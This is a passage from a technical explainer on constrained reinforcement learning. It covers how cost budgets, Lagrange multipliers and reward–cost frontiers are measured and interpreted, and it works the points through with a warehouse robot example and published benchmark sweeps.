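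Brahmanage and Kumar show that when outcomes are random, subtracting the actual cost from the remaining budget after each step no longer guarantees the limit. Their rule subtracts the expected cost instead. Suppose the warehouse robot starts a shift with a budget of 1 contact (ignoring discounting). The lowest possible future cost is always zero, because the robot can go slowly for the rest of the shift. A fast step near the packing stations has an expected cost of 0.08, so the rule permits it and reduces the budget to 0.92, whether or not the robot touches anybody. After 12 such steps only 0.04 remains, so the rule forbids a thirteenth.

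Any policy that follows this rule meets the limit on average if the estimates of lowest cost are right. Some policies that break the rule also meet the limit, so the rule can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a shortcut causes 2 contacts on average and the budget is 1. The best randomised policy takes the shortcut on half the shifts, but the rule never permits the shortcut. In small grid worlds where a linear programme can compute the true optimum, both the optimum and the rule's policy met the limit. The rule's policy earned slightly less reward, and the gap shrank as the world became less random.

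On larger problems, Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 benchmark tasks, each with three cost limits and three seeds, and its average cost was within the limit on all 38. Four other methods that accept a budget were less reliable. On the largest group, 21 simulated robot tasks, their average costs were 106%, 76%, 318% and 110% of the limit. The 106% was for the Constrained Decision Transformer, so its close tracking of the limit did not carry over to every task. Brahmanage and Kumar also report that training and evaluation took a few minutes on one graphics card, against two to three hours for the other methods, though they call the comparison approximate.

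Their own policies used only 57% of the budget on average in that largest group, and 67% and 81% in the other two. Plotting return against the requested budget would therefore give a curve that is too low, and plotting it against measured cost would correct part of the error. The main results also average over the three limits, so they show the method's overall performance but not the shape of any frontier.

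*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to adapt to tasks it has never seen, each with a hidden goal or hidden speed limit, using only the record of its own recent episodes and no change to its weights. At every step the network receives the remaining budget. Its training data come from a teacher that explores more when more budget is left. When the teacher always started with the largest budget, the data contained no examples of how to behave with a small one. Varying the starting budget gave higher return and lower cost at test time in two of five environments.

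Kwon and colleagues also add a multiplier that works after training. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost). After each episode, λ rises if the episode went over budget and falls if it stayed under. With the multiplier, the mean cost was lower in all five environments, but the final return was also lower in four. The multiplier does not guarantee that the agent meets the budget, because the network predicts only the cost of the next step. This λ is not a shadow price, even though the update looks the same, because it acts on the probabilities of actions and is not in units of return per unit of cost.

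### Walking from corner to corner

If the model is small and fully known, a computer can find the frontier exactly. Neighbouring corners of the frontier are deterministic policies that differ in one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) used this property to search for the frontier in discounted problems, in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*

The warehouse robot has only two states that matter, aisles and stations, so we can follow the search by hand. The search starts by solving one ordinary problem with any positive weights. With λ = 1, this gives policy C (90 deliveries, 10 contacts). The search then evaluates every policy that differs from C in one state. Going slowly near the stations gives B (70 deliveries, 2 contacts), and going slowly in the aisles gives D (60 deliveries, 8 contacts). B is better than D on both counts, so the search discards D and moves to B.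 The only new neighbour of B is A (40 deliveries, no contacts). From A, the search finds only B and D again, so it stops, having found all three corners, A, B and C.

The gain is larger in bigger problems. With 8 states and 7 actions there are 7⁸ deterministic policies, nearly 5.8 million, but each has only 48 neighbours. The search visits each corner of the frontier once, and after the first step it only evaluates policies, which takes much less computation than finding an optimal one. An older method, Optimistic Linear Support, solves a new optimisation problem at every step, for the weights that look most promising. Li, Ju and Shroff compared the methods on random problems with 5 and 8 states. Their search recovered the complete frontier each time, while the running time of a brute-force check grew exponentially with the number of actions.

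Luo and Pappas extended the geometry to systems that run forever. In one of their examples, a sensor tracks a changing quantity and sends its estimates over an unreliable radio link. Sending more often uses more energy but keeps the receiver better informed. Every corner of this frontier is a threshold policy, under which the sensor transmits once some quantity reaches a set level, so the whole frontier can be found by evaluating the thresholds, without solving any decision problem. Luo and Pappas also prove that anyone who always prefers an improvement in one objective when the others stay the same will find their best choice on the frontier. With two objectives, a mixture of at most two deterministic policies achieves that choice.

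Exact search finds the corners of the frontier and, by mixing them, every point on the lines between them. It never returns points in a dent, because mixtures fill dents in. It also needs the full table of transition probabilities, which a designer seldom has for a robot and never has for a language model. In those cases, the designer can use sweeps or budget-conditioned policies.

### Eight frontiers

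Spoor and colleagues ran an unusually large sweep on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot problems. In four navigation tasks, a small robot that can turn and drive has to circle (PointCircle), reach goals (PointGoal), press buttons (PointButton) or push a box (PointPush) without touching certain objects or entering certain areas. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to move forward as fast as possible, and exceeding a speed limit counts as cost.

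For each task they trained an agent at each of the 25 values of λ, with ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. They recorded return and cost over the last 5% of training, averaged over seeds, and drew a smoothed curve through the points. The sweep took 2,000 runs, and comparing three ways of setting λ took another 480. At about 23 core-hours per run, the 2,480 runs used about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. A single task's frontier required 250 runs, about 15 days on the same machine. That is a modest amount of computing for a company deploying one robot, but few research groups would repeat it for every new benchmark.

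Three of the curves have clearly different shapes.

The PointCircle frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a budget of 150 gives hardly more return than a budget of 30. The frontier may flatten at an even lower cost. In the separate comparison runs, the best result was a return of 46.1 at a cost of 23.4, but a fixed λ reached 43.4 at a cost of only 3.9, which is about 6% less return for five-sixths less cost.

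PointButton's frontier has a nearly constant slope, so lowering the cost by one unit loses about the same amount of return at any budget. In the comparison runs, return rose from 0.47 at a cost of 7.8 to 5.59 at a cost of 26.7, a slope of 0.27. The Button results of Li, Ruan and Geng, mentioned earlier, gave a slope of about 0.3 between cost limits of 20 and 40. A frontier like this has no natural stopping point, so the choice of budget depends entirely on how bad a unit of cost is.

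The measured reward–cost curve for Hopper is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300. The comparison runs fit the flat stretch very well. One method earned a reward of 1,682.5 at a cost of 24.5 and 1,682.9 at a cost of 357.8, so 333 extra units of cost added only 0.4 to the reward. The slope of a true frontier that includes mixtures of policies never rises as the budget grows, so the second steep part can't belong to one. A multiplier near such a part needs special care.

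Spoor and colleagues report that the slopes are generally steeper in the velocity tasks than in the navigation tasks. They attribute this to the scale of returns and costs, but still conclude that the velocity tasks are more restrictive. That conclusion doesn't follow from raw slopes, which depend on those scales. On PointGoal, raising the cost from 9 to 26 more than tripled the return, from 6.6 to 22.8. Hopper's return changed far less in relative terms over a much wider range of costs.

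### Three ways to set λ

The 480 comparison runs covered each task at two cost limits, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. The first method held λ fixed at the value the sweep suggested for that limit. The second, *gradient ascent*, is the usual update and changes λ in proportion to the overshoot. Under this update λ tends to oscillate, because it keeps rising while the cost is too high and then takes time to fall. The third, *PID control*, comes from engineering and sets λ from the current overshoot, the accumulated overshoot and the rate at which cost is rising. Spoor and colleagues switched off the rate term, following common practice, and tried only one setting of the other two.

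The table lists the best method for each task, meaning the one with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit. It also lists the fixed λ for each limit and the limits Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

| Task | Fixed λ (tight, loose limit) | Best at tight limit | Best at loose limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 1.07, 0.80 | fixed λ | PID | 20, 150 |
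| PointGoal | 4.67, 2.31 | gradient ascent | none met the limit | 15, 40 |
| PointButton | 7.95, 4.33 | gradient ascent | PID | 50, 150 |
| PointPush | 2.24, 0.73 | gradient ascent | PID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 1.11, 0.07 | gradient ascent | PID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 1.19, 0.53 | gradient ascent | gradient ascent | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70, 0.79 | PID | fixed λ | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 1.28, 0.61 | PID | gradient ascent | 5, 400 |

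The same method won at both limits only on Walker2d. Of the 15 cases with a winner, gradient ascent won seven, PID six and the fixed λ two. Average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases with PID, 7 with the fixed λ and 4 with gradient ascent, which never exceeded it by more than 2.8 units.

The values of λ are not shadow prices, because the training code rescales the reward and cost parts of the update before combining them. A value chosen for one task and limit also transfers poorly to others. At a limit of 25, the suggested λ ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across tasks. For Hopper at a limit of 400, it was 0.07, below the smallest value in the sweep.

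The exact ranking is less reliable than the general finding that no method always wins. On PointGoal at a limit of 25, the fixed λ missed the limit by 0.48 (with a spread between runs of 1.8) and gradient ascent missed it by 0.52 (with a spread of 0.6), so a slightly more lenient rule would have produced a winner. On Hopper at a limit of 400, PID beat gradient ascent by 30 points of return, but the spread between runs was about 150.

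The spread also matters for safety. HalfCheetah with a fixed λ had an average cost of 284, under its limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 428. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide is possible only if some individual costs were above 850, more than twice the limit. Ant with a fixed λ at a limit of 25 returned −2,602 on average, with a standard deviation of 6,697. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that an individual run is more likely to comply. Their frontiers would show how much return the stricter limit would sacrifice. The loss would be close to zero on the flat part of Hopper's frontier and proportional to the size of the margin on PointButton.

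We can also read the comparison as a budget sweep with two budgets per task. On Ant, gradient ascent earned 3,387 at the limit of 25 and 2,727 at the limit of 400. The best attainable return cannot fall when the limit loosens, so at least the second result was below the frontier. The second result's standard deviation, 1,055, was larger than the difference between the two returns. A manager who relied on these two points would conclude that a stricter limit does not reduce return on this task, when the more likely explanation is that training went badly.

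### Testing at 25

Many benchmarks use a single cost limit, often 25. *CRAX*, published in June 2026, still calls a policy safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. On the curves of Spoor and colleagues, the effect of this limit varies widely by task. On PointCircle, 25 is just past the corner, where the limit hardly matters. On Hopper, it is almost exactly at the corner, so a small error in either direction changes what the test measures. On PointButton, it is on a steady slope.

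A ranking at 25 therefore depends both on the quality of an algorithm and on where 25 happens to fall on each task's frontier. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two limits, one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part (three for Hopper, which has three parts). None of their recommended limits is 25. Their own comparison covered only 5 of the 17 limits they recommend, so it doesn't show how the three methods rank at the other 12. On PointButton, where the slope hardly changes, the two limits can differ in cost but not much in steepness.

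### What the curves depend on

All eight frontiers come from agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps and learns only from fresh experience. Spoor and colleagues repeated the PointCircle sweep for SAC, which also reuses old experience, with 15 values of λ and five seeds. The curve had a different shape, and PPO reached the better trade-off. The frontier v(d) is a property of the task, so the SAC curve must lie below it wherever PPO did better. The SAC curve may still be the relevant one for someone who will deploy an agent trained with SAC.

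Smoothing also affects the results. The fixed λ for each limit came from a smoothed graph of cost against λ, and new runs with that λ often had a different cost. On PointCircle, the λ chosen for a cost of 25 produced a cost of 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute these mismatches to the smoothing. For example, the warehouse robot's contacts jump from 10 to 2 as λ passes 2.5, so a smooth curve would wrongly suggest about 5 contacts near that value. Where a frontier has a sharp corner or a straight stretch, raw points are safer than a smooth line. Smoothing may also explain why return briefly rose by a small amount on PointPush and Hopper as the penalty on cost increased.

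Spoor and colleagues warn that a steep slope does not mean a task is hard to learn. The slope measures how much return a tighter limit removes from the best policies found, and an algorithm may find those policies easily. All three methods met a limit of 10 on the steep part of PointCircle, with returns above 41, but none of them quite met a limit of 25 on PointGoal.

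## How far can a reported curve or multiplier be trusted?

The points on a measured frontier come from finished training runs, and runs that adjust λ also log its value. Reporting that logged value as the budget's shadow price is usually a mistake, even though λ equals the shadow price at the optimum. The logged λ is often still oscillating when training stops, and much training code puts it in units other than return per unit of cost.

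### Why λ swings

The usual rule, *dual ascent*, changes λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

where J_C is that round's cost and η is a small step size. Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 5 contacts and, generously, that each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ. When λ is below 2.5, that policy is C, which makes 10 contacts, so λ rises by 5η. When λ is above 2.5, it is B, which makes 2 contacts, so λ falls by 3η. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.05, λ climbs past 2.5 and then repeats a cycle of eight values between 2.25 and 2.95. With η = 1 and a start at 0.1, the eight values run from 0.1 to 7.1, and the last line of the log could show any of them.

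The average multiplier over a full cycle is more useful. It is 2.6 with the small step and 3.6 with the large one, compared with a true shadow price of 2.5. The robot also runs C in three of eight rounds, the same share as in the best mixture, although no single round produces a policy with 5 contacts.

Real agents need many rounds to react to a new λ, which makes the swings longer. λ keeps rising until cost comes back down to the budget, and by then it is so high that cost keeps falling. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed this on a simulated four-legged robot, where cost and λ moved a quarter of a cycle apart. Badly tuned integral controllers, which react only to accumulated error, produce the same pattern. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they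 tested.

Under a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, the policy's parameters move like a weight on a spring. The damping comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so they have no curvature and the constrained problem has no damping in that form, though a neural network adds curvature through its weights.

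PID control supplies damping by setting

λ = K_P × overshoot + K_I × accumulated overshoot + K_D × latest rise in cost,

with negative values replaced by zero. The first term added the missing damping in the experiments of Stooke and colleagues and kept return high over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings in cost, but return fell, because the weight on cost now jumped between its extremes. A calm cost curve is therefore no evidence that λ is calm. Under PID control, λ also contains the overshoot of the moment. With K_P = 1, one of their settings, a round that is 10 units over budget adds 10 to λ, unless smoothing softens the signal. Anyone who wants a price should take the accumulated term alone, since the other two vanish once cost settles at the budget.

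A smaller step size makes λ steadier. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared safe-learning methods on six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving. It found that raising the step size of λ could degrade performance dramatically, most of all in a method that learns a separate λ for each situation, and it advises keeping that step size far below the policy's. Convergence theory supports this advice. According to Spoor and colleagues, Borkar proved in 2005 that gradient ascent on λ reaches λ* if the policy settles on a much faster timescale.

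A slowly updated λ may not reach the shadow price, λ*, before training ends. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied a task's rewards by 10, λ* also had to grow tenfold, and the logged λ had not reached it by the end of the run. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the software library SafePO, gives code that starts λ at 0.001 and updates it once per epoch with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the signal. With that code's step size of 0.035, λ moves by at most roughly 0.035 per epoch, whether the cost is 1 or 25 above the limit, so it could climb to about 17.5 over 500 epochs. If λ is still climbing when the log ends, the shadow price is probably higher than the last logged value, but the log doesn't show by how much.

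### Converting λ into a price

Even a settled λ may need converting if it is read from a plot. Some plots show u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the weight that falls on cost, so the shadow price is u/(1 − u). When u is near 1, a small error in reading it causes a large error in the shadow price. For example, u = 0.93 gives 13.3 and u = 0.95 gives 19. Stooke and colleagues and SafePO also divide the policy update by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't produce huge steps. This changes the length of the step but not the point at which the update becomes zero, so the shadow price is still λ.

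Other rescalings do change λ. Policy updates use *advantages*, which measure how much more reward (or cost) an action brings than the policy's average in the same situation. Much training code standardises advantages by dividing them by their standard deviation. If it does so separately for reward and cost, the agent weighs

(reward advantage)/σ_r − λ × (cost advantage)/σ_c,

and the price is λ × σ_r/σ_c. The library OmniSafe, according to its own page on *Lagrangian Methods*, has separate switches for standardising each kind of advantage and for normalising the rewards and costs themselves. SafePO can also normalise rewards and costs, and its developers found that normalising rewards did not consistently help. Two logs from the same library can therefore show λ in different units.

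At a budget of 5, the warehouse robot hurries on three-eighths of its steps near the packing stations. Only steps near the stations involve a choice, and a fast step there delivers 0.2 more parcels than a slow one and adds 0.08 contacts. Over a whole shift, the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.048 parcels for reward and 0.019 contacts for cost, a ratio of 2.5. After standardising, the two sets of advantages are identical, so the robot is indifferent between fast and slow at λ = 1. The logged multiplier is therefore 1, while the price is 2.5 parcels per contact, which is the ratio of the standard deviations. At a budget of 1, where the price is 15, the logged multiplier would again be 1.

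Stooke and colleagues also proposed multiplying the cost part of the update by

β = ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖,

where g_r and g_c are the gradients of return and cost, the directions in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise each of them fastest, and ‖·‖ is a gradient's length. The price is then λ × β. They chose β precisely to push the optimal λ towards 1, so that one setting of the controller would suit many tasks. With β, the learning curves were nearly identical when they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. This makes tuning easier, but it also removes the price from λ.

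The table gives the conversions, along with the value the log would show for the robot at a budget of 5. The price at that budget is always 2.5 deliveries per contact.

| What the log shows | Price | Logged value |
|---|---|---|
| λ, with the whole update divided by 1 + λ | λ | 2.5 |
| u = λ/(1 + λ) | u/(1 − u) | 0.71 |
| λ, with reward and cost advantages standardised separately | λ × σ_r/σ_c | 1 |
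| λ, with the cost gradient multiplied by β | λ × β | 1 |

Stooke and colleagues compare an episode's undiscounted cost with the budget but update the policy using discounted advantages. λ therefore weighs discounted return against discounted cost, while the budget limits undiscounted cost. λ matches the undiscounted trade-off between return and cost only if discounting shrinks the effects on both by the same factor, and there is no simple conversion when it doesn't.

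A λ reported in rescaled units can rank tasks in the wrong order of shadow price if it isn't converted. In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, the trained policies' return rose by about 0.27 per unit of cost on PointButton and about 0.98 on PointGoal between cost limits of 10 and 25, so the shadow price was higher on PointGoal. But the suggested λ at a limit of 25, in rescaled units, was 4.33 on PointButton and 2.31 on PointGoal.

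### Estimating the price from two budgets

Those two figures come from the simplest alternative to the logged λ, which is to train policies at two neighbouring budgets and divide the difference in return by the difference in cost. This needs no knowledge of the code, and its error bar can be calculated from the spread between runs. The table gives this estimate for the gradient-ascent runs of Spoor and colleagues at limits of 10 and 25, with ten runs at each. The standard errors assume that noise in return is independent of noise in cost.

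| Task | Difference in return | Difference in cost | Price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 16.21 | 16.46 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| PointButton | 5.12 | 18.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| PointPush | 3.79 | 16.47 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| PointCircle | −0.63 | 10.33 | −0.06 | 0.35 |

The estimate is good enough to use for the first three tasks. For PointCircle it is negative, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.6, although a true shadow price cannot be negative. The PID runs on that task give 0.25 with a standard error of 0.09, so the choice of training method affects the estimate as much as noise does.

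Each of these prices is an average over a cost range 10 to 19 units wide. Budgets closer together would better approximate the price at a single budget, but the difference in return would be harder to distinguish from noise. On PointGoal, the difference between the two mean returns has a standard error of 1.15. That is small when the budgets are 16 units apart and the returns differ by 16. At budgets one unit apart, the expected difference is about 1, and the standard error is about the same. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,300 runs at each budget. At 23 core-hours per run, estimating one price on one task would take about 60,000 core-hours, more than the whole study of eight tasks.

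In general, the standard error of the price is proportional to 1/(h√n), where h is the distance between the budgets and n is the number of runs at each. Halving h therefore takes four times as many runs for the same precision. The difference between the mean costs is also noisy, with a standard error of 0.8 on PointGoal. If the budgets are one unit apart, the stricter one could easily have the higher measured cost, which would change the sign of the estimated price.

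Widely spaced budgets can also give a wrong shadow price, even without noise. For the warehouse robot, budgets of 1 and 5 contacts would give an estimate of 5.6 deliveries per contact, which is not the shadow price at either budget because the curve has a corner between them, at 2 contacts. A report of an estimated shadow price should therefore include its standard error and the range of costs it covers. Runs at several budgets help find corners, and a concave curve fitted to all of them cannot produce a negative shadow price.

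More runs don't remove errors in training itself. Each measured return is a lower bound on v(d), but the difference between two of them can be above or below the true difference. If the robot's training finds the best policy at 5 contacts and falls 5 deliveries short at 1 contact, the estimated price rises from 5.6 to 6.9. If it falls 5 short at 5 contacts instead, the estimate drops to 4.4. Tight budgets are often harder to train for, which would make the estimated price too high.

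### Estimating the price from gradients

A single policy can also yield a price if we know its gradients. Moving the parameters a small distance ε along the cost gradient raises cost by ε‖g_c‖² and return by ε⟨g_r, g_c⟩, where the angle brackets mean the dot product. The return gained per unit of cost is therefore

⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖².

This ratio is central to the algorithm in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which does not learn λ. The algorithm removes the component of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient, so the remainder raises return without changing cost to first order. It then adds a term that moves cost towards the budget from either side, so a policy below the budget moves up to it. The update is equivalent to a penalised update whose multiplier is this ratio plus a correction for the distance from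 the budget. Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, cost converges to the budget, with a bound on the squared distance that shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. They also prove that if the policy itself converges, then g_r = λ* g_c, with λ* equal to the ratio.

Before convergence, the ratio is only the gain from one change to the policy. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with return gradient g_r = (3, 4) and cost gradient g_c = (2, 0). The ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. But changing the second parameter raises return without raising cost, so the policy is below the frontier and 1.5 is not the frontier's slope. The cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.6 here, whereas it is 1 at a converged policy with a positive price. A gradient-based price should therefore be reported with this cosine. Even then, the price applies only to policies that small changes to this network can reach.

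The practical version of the algorithm scales both gradients to length 1 before combining them, so the ratio it computes is the cosine of the angle between them, which has no units. Multiplying this ratio by ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖ recovers the shadow price, which is 0.6 × 5/2 = 1.5 in the example.

Noise biases the ratio downwards. An estimate of g_c from a batch of experience contains random errors, which inflate its squared length. If the errors' average squared length equals that of the true gradient, the denominator doubles and the estimated price is about half its true value, provided the errors in g_r are unrelated to those in g_c. Estimating the two factors of each product from separate batches removes most of this bias.

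Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on PointGoal, where it earned more return than two other methods and stayed closer to the limit. Their proofs don't cover the version they ran, which uses noisy gradients. They report return, cost and distance from the limit, but not how accurate the ratio is as a price. PointGoal would be a good place to check this. The average price between costs of about 9 and 26 is 0.98, so if the frontier is concave, the ratio should be at least 0.98 at the lower cost and at most 0.98 at the higher one.

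The ratio also helps correct a curve whose policies leave some of their budget unused. To first order, the lost return is the unused budget times the price. The PID runs on PointCircle had an average cost of 4.1 at a limit of 10. At a price of 0.25, the unused 5.9 amounts to about 1.5 points of lost return out of 41, much less than the spread between runs.

### When the environment changes

All of these estimates describe the environment in which the agent trained, usually a simulator. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained agents on ten simulated tasks until they met a cost limit. They then changed the physics, such as the length of a pole or of a walker's torso, without retraining. As the changes grew, return fell and the cost went further over its limit.

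In a further comparison on six tasks, agents were tested under nine or ten changed versions of each. Ordinary constrained agents overshot the limit by 0.18 or 0.19 on average, which is large, since the limits listed for four of the tasks are 0.1 or 0.115. Agents trained against the worst of three changed simulators overshot by 0.10. They also earned more return, 734 against 673 with one learning algorithm and 752 against 599 with the other, though the spread in each figure was between 57 and 93.

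The multipliers were even more misleading. On a walking robot, the ordinary agents met the limit in training and λ quickly fell to zero, which usually means the budget does not bind. The same agents did poorly at meeting the limit when the length of the robot's thighs changed. The agents trained for the worst case kept a positive, noisy λ even though their cost in the training simulator was well below the limit. This follows from their update rule, which compares the limit with an estimated cost in the worst simulator, whereas in a standard problem it would be a sign of unfinished training.

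Suppose the real packing hall is busier than the simulator, so that a fast step near the stations causes 0.12 contacts instead of 0.08 and delivers 0.25 parcels instead of 0.3. The robot trained for 5 contacts now makes 6.5 and delivers 75.6 parcels instead of 77.5. The price halves from 2.5 to 1.25 parcels per contact, since an extra fast step now gains 0.15 parcels for 0.12 contacts. Getting back to 5 contacts would lose about 1.9 parcels, compared with 3.75 if we used the simulator's price. The simulator therefore overstated both the robot's safety and the price of making it safer here.

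A difference between the simulator and the real system can also move a corner of the curve past the chosen budget. If only the aisles are riskier than in the simulator, with one contact per 75 fast steps instead of one per 150, policy B makes 4 contacts instead of 2. At a budget of 3, the simulated price is 2.5 and the real one is 7.5. Unlike a price from a single budget, a curve shows how close the budget is to a corner. One precaution is to run every policy from a sweep in several altered simulators and plot the resulting costs and returns, which takes test episodes but no new training. If the price changes a lot between simulators, quoting it to two digits overstates its precision.

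Training for the worst case protects against model mismatch but makes λ a less reliable measure of the frontier's slope. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, require the safety limit to hold in every environment in a set. The worst environment for reward may differ from the worst one for safety, and both can change with the policy. A point on a worst-case frontier can therefore combine the return from one environment with the cost from another, a result that no single deployment would produce. Sun and colleagues point out that strong duality may then fail, and the proof that λ* is the slope depends on it.

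Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the multiplier for this reason. They limit the highest cost at any step, in the worst environment, and train the agent on the larger of the worst-case loss divided by a constant β and the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. Their algorithm listing calls β a "Lagrangian multiplier", but it does not estimate a shadow price, because the designer sets it in advance according to how much violation is tolerable. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99, β must be at least 1,000. A reader who mistook that value for a shadow price would conclude that tightening the limit sacrifices a very large amount of reward.

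### When the reward is a proxy

A price is expressed in the units of the reward signal, so it can be wrong when that signal mismeasures what matters. Suppose the warehouse rewards its robot for scanned parcels, and the robot misplaces some of them when it hurries near the stations. A fast step there adds 0.2 scanned parcels but only 0.15 correctly delivered ones. At a budget of 5 contacts, the scanned count is 77.5 deliveries and the true count is 75.6, an error of about 2.5%. The price based on scans is 2.5 deliveries per contact, while the true price is 0.15/0.08, or about 1.9, so the error in the price is 33%. The price is a slope, so its error depends on how the error in deliveries changes with the budget. A reward signal can therefore be nearly right about total deliveries and badly wrong about the price. An error that inflated every delivery by 2.5% would inflate the price by only 2.5%.

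Errors in the cost signal have the same effect. If the robot's sensors register only half of all contacts, a shadow price of 2.5 per recorded contact is 1.25 per actual contact, and a budget of 5 recorded contacts allows 10 actual ones. Learned rewards also create a problem with units. The helpfulness score that Li and colleagues used for their language models has no natural scale, so a shadow price in points of that score is hard to compare with anything outside the experiment.

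Comparing policies trained under two budgets partly solves this problem, because it works for any outcome that somebody can measure. A warehouse can train both policies on scanned parcels, audit how many parcels each delivers correctly, and divide the difference by the difference in actual contacts. The result is the change in correct deliveries per additional contact for agents trained on the scanner's count. These agents may perform worse than the best policy for correct deliveries, but they are the ones the warehouse would run.

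## What changes when the frontier is non-convex?

The proof that λ* equals the slope of the frontier assumes the agent can choose at random between policies, and many operators would refuse to run such an agent. Suppose the warehouse's staff want the same driving rules on every shift, so the robot must run a single policy. Suppose also the engineers write a fifth policy, E, which drives fast in the aisles and at medium speed near the packing stations. A medium-speed step there delivers 0.14 parcels and causes 0.03 contacts on average, so E averages 74 deliveries and 5 contacts per shift.

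E is on the frontier, because every policy with more deliveries also makes more contacts. But no λ selects it. The penalised scores, leaving out the constant λd, are

A: 40; B: 70 − 2λ; E: 74 − 5λ; C: 90 − 10λ.

E beats B only if λ is below 4/3 and beats C only if λ is above 3.2, so it never beats both. A is still best when λ is above 15, B when it is between 2.5 and 15, and C when it is below 2.5. At λ = 2.5, B and C tie at 65, and E scores 61.5.

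A frontier point is *supported* if it is optimal for some fixed λ, and *unsupported* otherwise. E is unsupported because it lies 3.5 deliveries below the straight line from B to C.

### The price over a dent

At a budget of 5 contacts, the best penalised value is 77.5, reached at λ = 2.5. The best single policy makes 74 deliveries, so the duality gap is 3.5. Banning mixtures doesn't change the penalised value, because a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores and cannot exceed the largest of them. The optimal λ is therefore always the slope of the frontier with mixtures. Where the frontier without mixtures has a dent, this is the slope of the straight line across the dent.

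| Budget d | Best single policy | Deliveries | Deliveries with mixtures | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| 2 | B | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 5 | E | 74 | 77.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | E | 74 | 80 | 6 |
| 10 | C | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A manager who reads λ = 2.5 as a shadow price would expect to lose 2.5 deliveries by tightening the budget from 5 to 4 and to gain 2.5 by loosening it to 6. In fact, tightening would lose 4 deliveries and loosening would gain none.

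The bound on large changes also gets weaker. With a duality gap of G at budget d, no single policy scores more than v(d) + G at λ*, and the earlier argument then gives

v(d′) ≤ v(d) + G + λ* (d′ − d).

Loosening the budget from 5 to 10 therefore adds at most 12.5 + 3.5 = 16 deliveries, which is what policy C adds. The bound is useless for small changes. For a cut from 5 to 4, it shows only that deliveries rise by at most 1, but a tighter budget can't raise them at all.

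Comparing slopes between measured policies reveals dents in the frontier. Each extra contact adds 15 deliveries from A to B, 1.33 from B to E, and 3.2 from E to C. On a concave frontier these slopes never rise, so the increase after E shows a dent there. More exactly, a point is supported if the smallest slope from it to any point at lower cost is at least as large as the largest slope from it to any point at higher cost.

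Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that, for any number of objectives, fixed weights find only the policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by straight lines between policies. In their example, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies all the company's clients, even though no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable.

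In this example, the unsupported policy E is attractive only to someone with a hard limit of 5, or to someone for whom each further contact in a shift is much worse than the one before. If every contact were as bad as losing some fixed number of deliveries, E would never be the best choice. B would be at least as good if that number were 2.5 or more, and C would be better if it were less. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the supported policies are enough unless the user's preferences are non-linear and the policy must be deterministic, in which case the full set of undominated policies is necessary.

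### Where dents come from

A ban on randomized policies is the simplest source of non-convexity. It leaves separate reward–cost points, which need not lie on a concave curve.

The design of a neural network can have the same effect. Many robot controllers output an average speed and add a little random noise. Such a network can learn a slow, medium or fast speed near the packing stations, but it can't learn to go slow on five-eighths of its steps and fast on the rest. The medium speed delivers 0.14 parcels per step for 0.03 contacts, while randomising between slow and fast would deliver 0.175 parcels for the same number of contacts. So E could be the best policy this network can represent at a budget of 5, even if the warehouse did not object to randomness.

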